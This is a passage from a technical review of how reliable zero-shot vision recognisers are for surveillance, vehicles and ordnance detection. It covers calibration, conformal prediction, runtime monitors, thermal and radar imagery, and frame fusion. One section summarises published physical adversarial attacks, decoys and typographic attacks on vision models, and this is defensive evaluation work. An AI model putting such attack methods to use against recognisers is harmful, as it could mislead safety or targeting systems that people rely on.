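All of these scores would be easier to use if they matched the chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 are correct, as *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) explains. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the predictions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Cal-DETR* (2023) gives the formula:

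ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 45 are correct (75%). The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 28 are correct (70%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. For detectors, precision replaces accuracy.

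CLIP is fairly well calibrated before tuning. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) reports an average expected calibration error of 4.4% on new classes across 11 image collections. After a common form of prompt tuning on other classes, the error on the new classes rose to 13.8%. For aircraft types, it rose from 6.6% to 28.4%. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models become underconfident about the classes used in tuning and overconfident about new ones. Tuning a system on known vehicles may therefore make its confidence scores for new vehicles less reliable.

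Open-vocabulary detectors tend to be underconfident instead. Soon and Hsieh examined 56,630 boxes from Grounding DINO and found that scores were too low for objects of every size. They report that calibration was worst for small objects, with an average gap of 0.384, compared with 0.205 for large ones.

Their ECE figures, 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones, do not support that conclusion. ECE can't be smaller than the average gap when both weight every box equally, so the 0.384 is probably an average that weights each bin equally. Most small objects would then fall in low-scoring bins where the gap is modest, and the few with higher scores may be correct much more often than those scores imply.

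Soon and Hsieh also tested a simple correction that raises the scores of small objects, for example from 0.10 to 0.17. It halved the ECE for small objects, and the share of them found among the ten highest-scoring boxes rose from 34.7% to 41.5%. But it also raised the scores of false alarms, and average precision for small and large objects together fell from 0.500 to 0.476. *Detecting Everything in the Open World* (2023) describes a similar correction for novel classes. Detectors give higher scores to the classes they trained on, so the correction divides each score by an estimate of the detector's bias towards that class.

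Good calibration on listed classes does not protect against unlisted ones, because when the right name is missing from the list, every answer is wrong, whatever its confidence. These tests of CLIP did not cover that case, since the "new" classes were missing from the tuning data but their names were on the list.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, with a stated chance that the set contains the correct label. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, but needs labelled examples that the developer did not use for training.

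Suppose a developer has 99 such examples and will accept an error rate of 10%:

1. For each example, compute 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the result in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the threshold, q.
4. For a new crop, return every label for which 1 minus the confidence is no more than q.

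If the 90th smallest result is 0.85, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. A crop that scores 0.50 for "T-72", 0.35 for "T-62", 0.10 for "lorry" and 0.05 for "boat" gets the set {T-72, T-62}. An operator can see that the system has narrowed the answer to two types of tank.

The guarantee holds if the new case resembles the 99 examples, because its result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than q, so the set contains the correct label 90% of the time.

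That 90% is an average. With a particular set of 99 examples, the true rate will typically be within about 6 points of it. The rate can also differ between classes. If nine in ten vehicles are lorries, a system could cover 96% of the lorries and 40% of the tanks and still reach 90% overall. Setting a separate threshold for each class solves this, but a 10% error rate then requires at least nine labelled examples per class, and a zero-shot class has none.

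The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration examples. Suppose the developer collected the 99 examples at 1,000 m and the system now observes vehicles at 4,000 m. If the correct label's result exceeds 0.85 in 40% of the distant cases, the sets will contain the correct label only 60% of the time, and nothing in the output will indicate the change. Ninety-nine frames of the same tank don't count as 99 examples, because they are nearly identical. Editing the word list changes the confidence scores, so the developer must recalculate the threshold after every edit.

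Unlisted objects are a more basic problem, because the set can contain only listed labels. If a fifth of the objects are unlisted and the system covers 90% of the rest, it covers only 72% overall. An empty set could serve as a warning, but softmax scores may keep the set from ever being empty. With six labels, the highest score is always at least 1/6, or about 0.167, which is above the 0.15 needed to enter the set.

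A variant of the method tests directly for unknown objects. The developer gives each of 99 known objects a strangeness score, such as its distance in embedding space. For a new object, the system counts how many of the 99 are at least as strange, adds one and divides by 100. If four are, the result is 0.05, and a rule that rejects anything at or below 0.10 would reject the object. This rule limits wrongful rejections to 10% of known objects, but it does not guarantee how many unknown objects the system will catch.

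Two extensions help when conditions change. The first gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. If most examples come from daytime but the system will work mainly at night, the night examples count for more. The developer must know how the mix has changed and already have some night examples. If there are only 19, the threshold will be based on little evidence.

The second extension adjusts the error setting, α, after each answer:

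new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Over a long period, about 10% of the sets will miss, even if conditions keep changing. But the system must be given the correct label soon after each prediction, which rarely happens in surveillance. The system can also miss many times in a row just after a change, when a vehicle may have only seconds to react.

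### Unexpected objects on the road

A car's camera will eventually record something that nobody put on the list, such as a fallen pallet or a loose animal. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this problem with BDD100K, a collection of road scenes with ten listed classes. The unlisted objects came from COCO and OpenImages, after the researchers removed any classes that overlapped with the ten. The table shows FPR95, the share of unlisted objects that each detector accepted as listed ones:

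| Detector | Objects from COCO | Objects from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| YOLO-World, prompt tuning only | 47.0% | 15.1% |
| YOLO-World, with negative words | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Grounding DINO, with negative words | 17.8% | 11.5% |
| WFS (conventional detector) | 21.8% | 7.8% |

Prompt tuning alone made rejection worse, which fits the finding that it causes overconfidence about new classes. Negative words helped both open-vocabulary detectors. But on the COCO objects, WFS, which was designed to detect unknown objects and does not use language, did about as well as YOLO-World with negative words, so knowledge of language is evidently not essential for detecting unknown objects.

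These results probably understate how hard it is to recognise unlisted objects while driving. COCO and OpenImages contain everyday photographs, in which the unlisted objects often have different surroundings from the listed ones, so a detector might separate the two partly by their backgrounds. It could not do this with a pallet on a motorway, which has the same background as the cars. A stricter test would use images from the vehicle's own camera with obstacles in view or, for a boat, images of floating logs among waves and reflections.

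The test also scores only the objects that the detector boxed. For navigation, a missing box can matter more than a wrong label, because a vehicle can still brake for a pallet labelled "car" but can't avoid one that the detector missed.

### The cost of rejecting too much

A system can lower its error rate by rejecting more images, so a low error rate means little without the number of answers the system accepted. When Miller and colleagues required 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the best of the six classifiers kept only 11% of its correct answers. It had named 39,243 of the 50,000 listed images correctly, and about 4,400 of those answers remained after filtering, compared with about 1,050 for CLIP.

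When unknown objects are rare, wrongly rejecting even a small share of listed objects can create a lot of work for operators. If a camera records 990 listed objects and 10 unlisted ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of the listed objects rejects about 50 of them. Based on the 20.9% result for YOLO-World, it also rejects about eight of the ten unlisted objects. An operator who checks every "unknown" alert would look at about 58 objects, 50 of them listed, and would still miss about two of the unlisted ones.

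## Unfamiliar terrain, weather and sensors, and deliberate deception

A system can also fail on an object that it knows well, because the surroundings, the weather or the sensor has changed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They ran it on 2,212 synthetic images and found an error in 20.2% of them. They then altered the same images to imitate bad weather or a faulty camera. The runways and the aircraft's position stayed the same, but the share of images with an error rose:

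| Change to the image | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Sensor noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Fog degraded the detector's performance the least at these strengths. The detector had been trained on thousands of labelled images of runways, so unfamiliarity with runways does not explain its errors.

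### How the surroundings change the answer

A box around a vehicle always includes some background, which affects the embedding of the crop. Suppose, as a simplification, that the crop's embedding is a weighted average of the vehicle's embedding (60%) and the background's (40%). Let "tank" have the embedding (1, 0), "boat" (0, 1), and the vehicle alone (0.8, 0.4), which is closer to "tank".

When the vehicle is on sand, whose embedding is (0.4, 0.2), the crop's embedding is (0.64, 0.32). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with "tank" and 0.45 with "boat". If rain makes the ground look like water, whose embedding is (0, 1), the crop's embedding becomes (0.48, 0.64). The similarity with "tank" falls to 0.60 and the similarity with "boat" rises to 0.80, so the system labels the vehicle "boat", although the vehicle's contribution to the embedding has not changed.

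A new viewpoint changes which parts of the object are visible. From the front, a tank's long gun shrinks to a small circle and the wheels along its side disappear. From above, the roof fills most of the view. Tsourveloudis found that detectors trained on ground-level photographs did badly on aerial images. Lower resolution removes small details first, such as hatches and the gaps between wheels, and leaves an outline that several types of vehicle may share.

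### Thermal images

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera mainly records the heat that objects radiate. How bright a surface looks depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well the material radiates. Over all wavelengths, the radiated power per unit of area is:

M = ε σ T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, T is the absolute temperature and σ is a physical constant. If two panels at 27 °C have emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90, and the camera assumes 0.90 for both, the first appears about 4 °C warmer than it is (ignoring reflected heat). Paints that look identical to the eye can therefore differ in a thermal image, and markings that differ from their background only in colour can disappear.

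The same vehicle also looks different in thermal images during the day as the sun warms one side or the engine cools. A model trained on web photographs has learned mostly from colour, texture and shading, which help much less in thermal images.

In *Thermal-Det*, Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a detector the missing cues. They used an image-conversion model to turn more than a million captioned photographs into artificial thermal images, kept the original bounding boxes, and deleted words about colour and lighting from the captions. They also trained the detector to imitate an ordinary detector on paired visible and thermal images. They report gains of 2–4% in average precision over existing open-vocabulary detectors, a modest improvement for so much training.

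The conversion model is probably limited by having to estimate temperatures from a photograph, which doesn't show whether an engine is running. The method needs no labels on real thermal images, but its detector trains on labelled objects in artificial ones. Its results are therefore zero-shot only for classes missing from that training set.

Large vision-language models have trouble with thermal images too. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, with about 55,000 questions. Most could tell a raw thermal image from a photograph, but they did worse when the same thermal data appeared in different colours. When asked to estimate a temperature, models often gave a typical body temperature or another fixed number, whatever the image showed.

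Shrivastava and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much extra training helps. They call the gains marginal in their abstract but report near-human performance on several tasks in their introduction. Their questions are mainly about people and temperatures, so the results don't show how well these models would name vehicles.

*Thermo-VL* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with two of four general models doing slightly better on thermal images than on visible ones. Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3% on thermal images and 83.0% on visible ones, but LLaVA-Next scored 78.7% on thermal and 90.0% on visible. If the two sets of images came with different questions, that may explain part of these gaps.

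Giving a model both images did not reliably help. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.3% with the pair, lower than with either kind alone. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) reports that even the strongest of 19 models had difficulty with such pairs. An operator who adds a thermal camera should test the combination, because a second sensor can reduce the accuracy of a model that has not learned to use it.

### Why a radar image depends on the angle

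In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes received along its path into a sharper image than the antenna could produce from one position. SAR works at night and through cloud, so it suits long-term surveillance.

The brightness of each pixel shows how much energy came back from that spot. A flat metal panel acts like a mirror and sends a strong echo back only if it faces the radar almost exactly. For a panel of width w and a wavelength λ, the echo falls from its maximum to zero at an angle θ given by:

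sin θ = λ / (2w)

At a wavelength of 3 cm, typical of the band used for MSTAR, a perfectly flat panel 1.5 m wide returns a strong echo over an angle of about 0.6 degrees. Real panels are less flat, but a small turn of the vehicle can still remove one bright spot and create another. Surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as the side of a hull and the ground, return energy over a much wider range of angles.

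Echoes from different parts of the vehicle can also fall in the same pixel, where they reinforce or cancel each other. If one part moves 0.75 cm closer to the radar, the signal's round trip shortens by 1.5 cm, or half a wavelength, which is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. This interference produces the grainy pattern known as speckle.

Shadows also depend on the radar's depression angle, d, measured down from the horizontal. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan(d). A vehicle 2.3 m high has a shadow of 7.5 m at 17 degrees, 8.6 m at 15 degrees and 2.3 m at 45 degrees. The standard MSTAR split uses only 17 and 15 degrees, so it leaves out most of this variation.

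### Which radar results are zero-shot

Measured radar images of a new vehicle are hard to get, so researchers have long trained models on simulated ones. A program calculates the echoes from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle. *SARVLM* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists two collections made for this purpose. SARSim, from 2017, has 21,168 simulated images in seven vehicle categories. SAMPLE, from 2019, pairs simulated images of ten vehicle types with measured ones, so researchers can train a model on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones.

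Simulations usually simplify details that can change the echoes, such as rough ground, open hatches and equipment tied to the hull. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that tries to reduce the resulting gap between simulated and measured images. It uses a generative image model to help build the three-dimensional models, then adapts the recogniser from simulated images to measured ones.

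Wang and colleagues call their approach zero-shot because it needs no measured images of the target. The recogniser still trains on labelled simulations, though, and someone has to know the vehicle's shape well enough to model it.

The model in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* is not zero-shot even in this weaker sense. The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT on 3,112 measured radar images, including at least 233 labelled images of every type in the test. Five versions saved during training averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best reached 98.2%. The researchers chose that version by its score on the test images and warn that it may do worse on new data.

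The same study included a small zero-shot trial, which mostly failed. After training the model to write short descriptions, the researchers asked it whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked and whether it was amphibious. The descriptions contained both facts, but the model nearly always repeated a whole description instead of answering. The training had apparently weakened its ability to respond in any other way.

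The errors also suggest that the model learned a shortcut. It often confused the BMP-2, a tracked vehicle, with the BTR-70, a wheeled one. The researchers had used a particular program to convert the images of only these two types, and they suspect that the model learned traces of the image compression. A shortcut like this can raise the score on a familiar collection and then fail with another sensor or processing method.

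Ma and colleagues come closer to a real zero-shot test. They trained SARCLIP, a CLIP-type model, on about 280,000 captioned radar images. To test it on MSTAR, they removed MSTAR and the two simulated collections from the training data. They counted an answer as correct if the right type was among the model's five best guesses, so random guessing among ten types would score 50%.

The table also shows what happened when they trained a simple classifier on each model's image features, using labelled radar images:

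| Model | Ten MSTAR types, zero-shot, five guesses | 25 types, zero-shot, five guesses | Ten MSTAR types, labelled training, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (web images) | 48.5% | 19.5% | 79.5% |
| RemoteCLIP (overhead photographs) | 60.1% | 18.6% | 76.7% |
| SARCLIP (radar images) | 60.5% | 40.8% | 86.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The web-trained model did no better than guessing on either zero-shot test. Its image features still contained useful information, since a classifier with 2,747 labelled images reached 79.5% using them. But the model lacked the link between those features and names such as "T-72" that zero-shot recognition requires.

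Training on radar images helped on the 25-type test, which includes ships and aircraft, but on the ten MSTAR types SARCLIP beat RemoteCLIP by only 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator who needed the first guess to be the right type would get it much less than 60% of the time. Zero-shot recognition by name barely works for armoured vehicles in radar images in these results.

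### Stating the conditions and checking them

Self-driving car engineers introduced the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the European aviation safety agency, EASA, has adapted it for machine learning. A surveillance system's domain might specify one model of thermal camera, open desert, dry weather and ranges up to 2,000 m.

Specifying a domain helps only if somebody notices when the system has left it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) calls it a "fail-unsafe" state when a self-driving car has left its domain unnoticed. The car may seem to drive normally, but if something then breaks, its ability to stop safely may depend on luck. A car near the edge of its domain could cross back and forth many times without detecting it.

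A runtime monitor is a separate check that warns of such problems while the system is running. Dario and colleagues built three for their runway detector:

- *Operating conditions.* This monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the range specified for landing.
- *Unusual images.* This one rejects images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
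- *Unusual model behaviour.* This one looks at numbers inside the detector and rejects results that differ from those of earlier correct detections.

The table shows the results on the unaltered images, as shares of all 2,212:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
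| Unusual model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but the detector had been right on three-quarters of the images they rejected. Some of these rejections were correct, since an image from outside the landing range should trigger the first monitor even if the detector succeeds. Still, Dario and colleagues consider the loss of usable images too high for a safety-critical system.

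The first monitor also covers only part of the domain. The stated conditions include clear daylight without fog, but the monitor could not check this because the image collection had no weather data. It would accept a foggy image if the aircraft's position was normal. Checking weather, lighting and ground conditions requires another sensor or a model that can recognise them in the image.

### A vision-language model as the monitor

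Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could do that checking for self-driving cars. The researchers, from Volkswagen, the L3S Research Center in Hanover and other organisations, listed 232 concepts that can matter to a car's operating domain. The list has 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" (such as a sign that is hard to read), 27 kinds of traffic sign and 12 weather conditions.

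The dataset contains ten images of each concept, 2,320 in total, mostly taken in daytime in Europe and the United States. Each image is labelled with its main concept only, even if others are visible. The dataset excludes moving objects such as pedestrians, for which specialised detectors already exist.

The wording of the task made a large difference. The table shows GPT-4o's recall, which here means the share of images for which its answers included the labelled concept:

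| Instructions | Recall |
|---|---|
| Five specialist prompts, with reasoning steps | 0.73 |
| As above, with each stage using earlier answers | 0.68 |
| Five specialist prompts, with clearer labels | 0.65 |
| Five specialist prompts | 0.59 |
| All the stages in one long prompt | 0.59 |
| Five specialist prompts, with retrieved descriptions | 0.53 |
| One plain list of all concepts | 0.40 |
| A second look at earlier answers | 0.36 |
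| Road type first, then concepts that fit it | 0.22 |

Each specialist prompt covered one category, such as signs or weather. The best version gave the model detailed steps for each category, for example to look for visible precipitation and then judge its strength. It used about 24,500 tokens of text per image, compared with 1,400 for the plain list, and submitted the image five times. That would be slow and expensive on a moving vehicle.

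Ünal and colleagues attribute the poor results at the bottom of the table to early mistakes that affect later steps. If the model mistakes a rural road for a motorway, for example, the next step may remove the correct concept from the options.

The researchers then gave the best prompt to four models:

| Recall by category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
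| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Road markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Traffic signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All images | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o scored 0.73 in the comparison of prompts and 0.72 here, a negligible difference. It beat Gemini in bad weather, but by only about four of the 120 images in that category. Ünal and colleagues suggest on the basis of this lead that GPT-4o may suit users who care most about bad weather, though Llama 4 Maverick did better than both.

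All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. The daytime images are a more lasting limitation, because a monitor also has to work in the dark, when it may be needed most.

The researchers ran a separate test of whether the models could locate road elements, using Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images. Because its labels cover the elements in each scene more fully, they could also measure precision:

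| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Gemini found the most elements, but 29% of its reports were wrong, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Recall was higher than in the first test mainly because this collection has fewer and broader categories, such as roads and buildings. The reported positions were rough. If the errors are fractions of the image's width, an error of 0.18 would be 180 pixels in an image 1,000 pixels wide, enough to point at the wrong object.

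Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a car to rely on such a monitor alone. They think it could be used sooner to check routes in advance or prepare simulations, where people can review the results.

### Why recall is not enough

The researchers could not count false alarms in the 2,320-image test because each image had only one label. When a model reported something other than that label, they could not tell whether it was wrong or had correctly identified something unlabelled. A model that reported all 232 concepts for every image would be useless, but it would have a recall of 1.0 and the test could not penalise it.

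This makes the prompts harder to compare. Five specialists may give more answers than a single prompt, which raises the chance of including the right one. A second look can remove false answers, but that cannot raise recall. The prompt that asked for a second look may therefore have given fewer false reports despite its low score of 0.36.

Suppose a monitor checks the road once a second for an hour, and conditions are unsuitable in 36 of the 3,600 checks. With a recall of 0.73, it detects about 26 of them. If it wrongly warns in 1% of the other checks, it raises about 36 false warnings, and 42% of all its warnings are correct. With the same recall but wrong warnings in 10% of those checks, it raises about 356 false warnings, and only 7% of all its warnings are correct.

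The precision figures from Mapillary Vistas don't show how reliable a monitor's warnings would be either. They cover roads, signs and buildings, which are common in that dataset, whereas a monitor should rarely issue a warning. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false warning could itself be dangerous if it made a car stop or hand over control in dense traffic.

A monitor may need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates a related monitor, which stops a robot when a task seems to be failing. It caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate in testing was 7.25%, above the 5% it had been set for. The researchers calculated that acting on the alarms was worthwhile only if the rate stayed below about 1%, because above that level the harm from stopping good runs outweighed the benefit of catching bad ones.

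*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a monitor meant to warn when a car's planned path leads to a collision. The monitor detected 34–54% of these episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71–84% with one every 30 seconds.

### When the monitor and the recogniser fail together

A monitor is most useful if it still works when the recogniser fails. Suppose bad weather makes the recogniser wrong on 20 out of 100 images, and the monitor fails to detect the weather in 27 of the 100. If the two failures are independent, about five images will be misidentified without a warning, but if they tend to occur on the same images, there could be as many as 20.

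If the monitor and the recogniser use the same kind of model, they are likely to fail in related ways. Both may turn the image into similar features, and both learned mainly from clear web photographs. If rain causes the recogniser to label wet sand as a lake, the monitor may also report a lake and no rain. Using a different company's model could help, but models trained on similar web data may still share many weaknesses.

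In the runway experiment, the monitor that used the detector's own internal numbers caught about 20% of the errors on the unaltered images. Under severe sensor noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images. The monitor caught only 6% of those failures, apparently because the noise had distorted the numbers it relied on.

The monitor based on brightness and other simple image measurements caught every error under severe noise, but only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors, so simple measurements also fail under some conditions. Camera noise does not affect a GPS receiver or a rain sensor, so these give more independent evidence, but each measures only one part of the operating domain.

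### Decoys, camouflage, printed patterns and misleading text

People can also change a scene to mislead a recogniser. A design-domain monitor may give no warning, because the deception can happen in clear daylight, at normal range and with a working sensor.

A good decoy is hard to reject because it looks like the target. Methods for recognising unknown objects check for a poor match with the listed classes, and a convincing decoy matches well. A crop of an imitation tank may rightly score highest for the word "tank", and a better naming model may give that label an even higher confidence. The mistake is to infer from appearance that the vehicle is real, so the system needs other evidence, such as a second kind of sensor or observation over time.

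Camouflage works earlier in the pipeline. It reduces the contrast between an object and its background, so the detector may give the object a very low score or draw no box around it. A distant or partly hidden vehicle is hard to detect in a similar way, but with camouflage someone has chosen the background to make detection harder.

Printed patterns, often called adversarial patterns, exploit the features a model has learned and can cause errors even when a person can still see the object. They can also work outside computer simulations. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues placed stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

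The effect can also shrink in physical tests. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a printed shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2, an older detector, in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. Movement, folds in the cloth and changes of angle alter the pattern that reaches the camera. Both studies targeted particular conventional models, so their percentages do not predict the effect on a current zero-shot pipeline.

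Misleading text is a problem specific to models that connect images with language. Web photographs often contain words that also appear in their captions, so CLIP learned to treat writing as evidence of what an image shows. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) photographed an apple with a paper label that read "iPod", and CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The test used a real object and a real label, but one example does not show how often this happens. A vision-language model that answers questions may recognise that the label and the object differ, but it still uses the text as evidence when naming the object.

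Defences often look better in their first tests than they do later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published methods for protecting classifiers against deliberately altered inputs, and got past all 13 by tailoring their attacks to each defence. A defence that stops a fixed set of known patterns may therefore offer little protection against an opponent who studies it.

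Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee but cover a narrower threat. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) protects an image classifier against any single square patch covering up to 2% of the image. On ImageNet, the protected classifier was 83.9% accurate on ordinary images, and for 62.1% of images its answer was provably correct whatever such patch was added. The guarantee does not cover larger patterns, nor does it cover decoys, which can deceive the system without altering the image.

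## Combining successive frames, and a field trial on unexploded ordnance

A moving camera usually records the same object in several frames, so a system has more than one chance to find and identify it. The fifth step of the pipeline combines the results from these frames. This can correct an error that affects only a few frames, but not one that occurs in every frame.

### Linking boxes into tracks

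The system first has to work out which boxes in neighbouring frames show the same object. Belhassen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Video Object Detection by Seq-Bbox Matching*, compute a distance between each box i in one frame and each box j in the next:

distance = 1 / (IoU × (vᵢ · vⱼ))

Here vᵢ lists box i's score for each class. The distance is small if the boxes overlap heavily and have similar scores. Suppose two boxes have an IoU of 0.5 and scores of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The dot product is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the distance is 1/(0.5 × 0.54), or 3.7. If the second box had scores of (0.1, 0.9), the distance would be 5.9.

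The program pairs the two boxes with the smallest distance between them, removes them from the list, and repeats until no possible pairs remain. Boxes that do not overlap have an infinite distance and never form a pair. A chain of paired boxes across several frames is called a tubelet.

The program then averages the class scores along the tubelet and gives every box in it the average. In this invented example, the detector has to choose between an artillery shell and a rocket:

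| Frame | Shell | Rocket | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Rocket |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Shell |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Rocket |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | Shell |

Averaging changes the label in frames 1 and 3 from "rocket" to "shell". A simple vote would keep "rocket", by two frames to one. Averaging gives more weight to the frame with the clearest result, which helps if the object was easier to see in that frame. But if glare caused the 0.90, averaging would replace two correct labels with a wrong one.

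Belhassen and colleagues also link tubelets across short gaps. If a detector finds an object in frames 1 to 6, misses it in frame 7 and finds it again in frames 8 and 9, the program can join the two tubelets and fill in the missing box. It estimates the box's position from the neighbouring boxes, and its score by averaging the two tubelets' scores, weighted by length. If the score for "shell" averages 0.6 over the first six frames and 0.2 over the last two, the filled-in box gets (6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2)/8 = 0.5.

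On ImageNet VID, a collection of ordinary video clips with 30 classes, the full method raised mean average precision from 74% to 80.9%. A version that used only past frames reached 78.2%, which is the more relevant figure for navigation because a vehicle that has to brake cannot wait for later frames.

### When the camera moves quickly

In ordinary video, overlap is a good clue that boxes in successive frames show the same object. In the clips that Belhassen and colleagues used, an object's boxes in successive frames had an IoU above 0.2 in 99.91% of cases. Overlap is less useful in video from a fast drone. *Robust and efficient post-processing for video object detection* (2020) points out that IoU depends strongly on how far things shift between frames, and that detectors do not always place their boxes reliably.

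Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024), in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models*, encountered this problem in a system they built at Draper to find unexploded ordnance from a drone. The objects were small, the drone was fast and the frame rate was low, so the boxes for one object in successive frames often had an IoU of zero. The researchers replaced IoU with 1/d, where d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

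This allows boxes to match without overlapping, but it can also link two different objects. Suppose two munitions lie 2 m apart along the flight path, and the drone moves 1.8 m between frames. In the second frame, the far munition appears 0.2 m from the near one's earlier position and 1.8 m from its own. Unless the class scores differed greatly, the program would match the two munitions and average their scores.

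Such mix-ups were probably uncommon in the Draper trial, which had about 20 objects on each stretch of runway. They would matter more where submunitions lie close together. Adjusting each box for the drone's known movement before matching would reduce the problem.

### Why ten looks may be little better than one

Palladino and colleagues estimate that each object stayed in the drone's view for about ten frames. Suppose a detector misses an object 40% of the time in any one frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is:

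0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

That is about one object in 9,500. But misses with the same cause are not independent. An object the colour of the runway has the same colour in every frame, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again.

Suppose one-third of the objects match the runway and the detector misses them 90% of the time, while it misses the rest only 15% of the time. The average miss rate in a single frame is still 40%. After ten frames, the detector will have found practically all the objects that stand out but missed 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the ones that match the runway. It therefore misses about 12% of all objects, more than 1,000 times the rate that the simple calculation predicts.

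The Draper trial may have included a case of this. The system sometimes failed to detect the BLU-26, a small round bomb, and the researchers suggest that its colour was too similar to the runway's. Averaging cannot help when the system produces no boxes for an object.

Extra frames also make false alarms more likely. If a patch of runway has a 1% chance of triggering a detection in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one in ten frames. A system can require several detections before it reports an object, but it will then miss real objects that the detector finds only once or twice.

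### Merging passes into a map

A tubelet covers only one continuous view. In the trial, the drone flew back and forth over the runway, so its camera could capture the same object again minutes later from the other direction. The second pass might clearly show an object that was in shadow on the first.

Palladino and colleagues combine the passes by joining the frames into a single picture of the runway, called a mosaic. A common method fits each new frame to the perspective of the first one. If the camera was tilted by even a few degrees in the first frame, the program shrinks or stretches later frames to continue that perspective. The Draper program avoids this by building the mosaic twice. It first slides the frames into place without changing their perspective, then fits each frame to this rough mosaic. It saves each frame's transformation and applies it to that frame's boxes, so that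 repeated detections of an object land on the same spot.

Each detection then adds a blurred spot to a heatmap:

H(x, y) = Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2aᵢ² − (y − yᵢ)² / 2bᵢ²)

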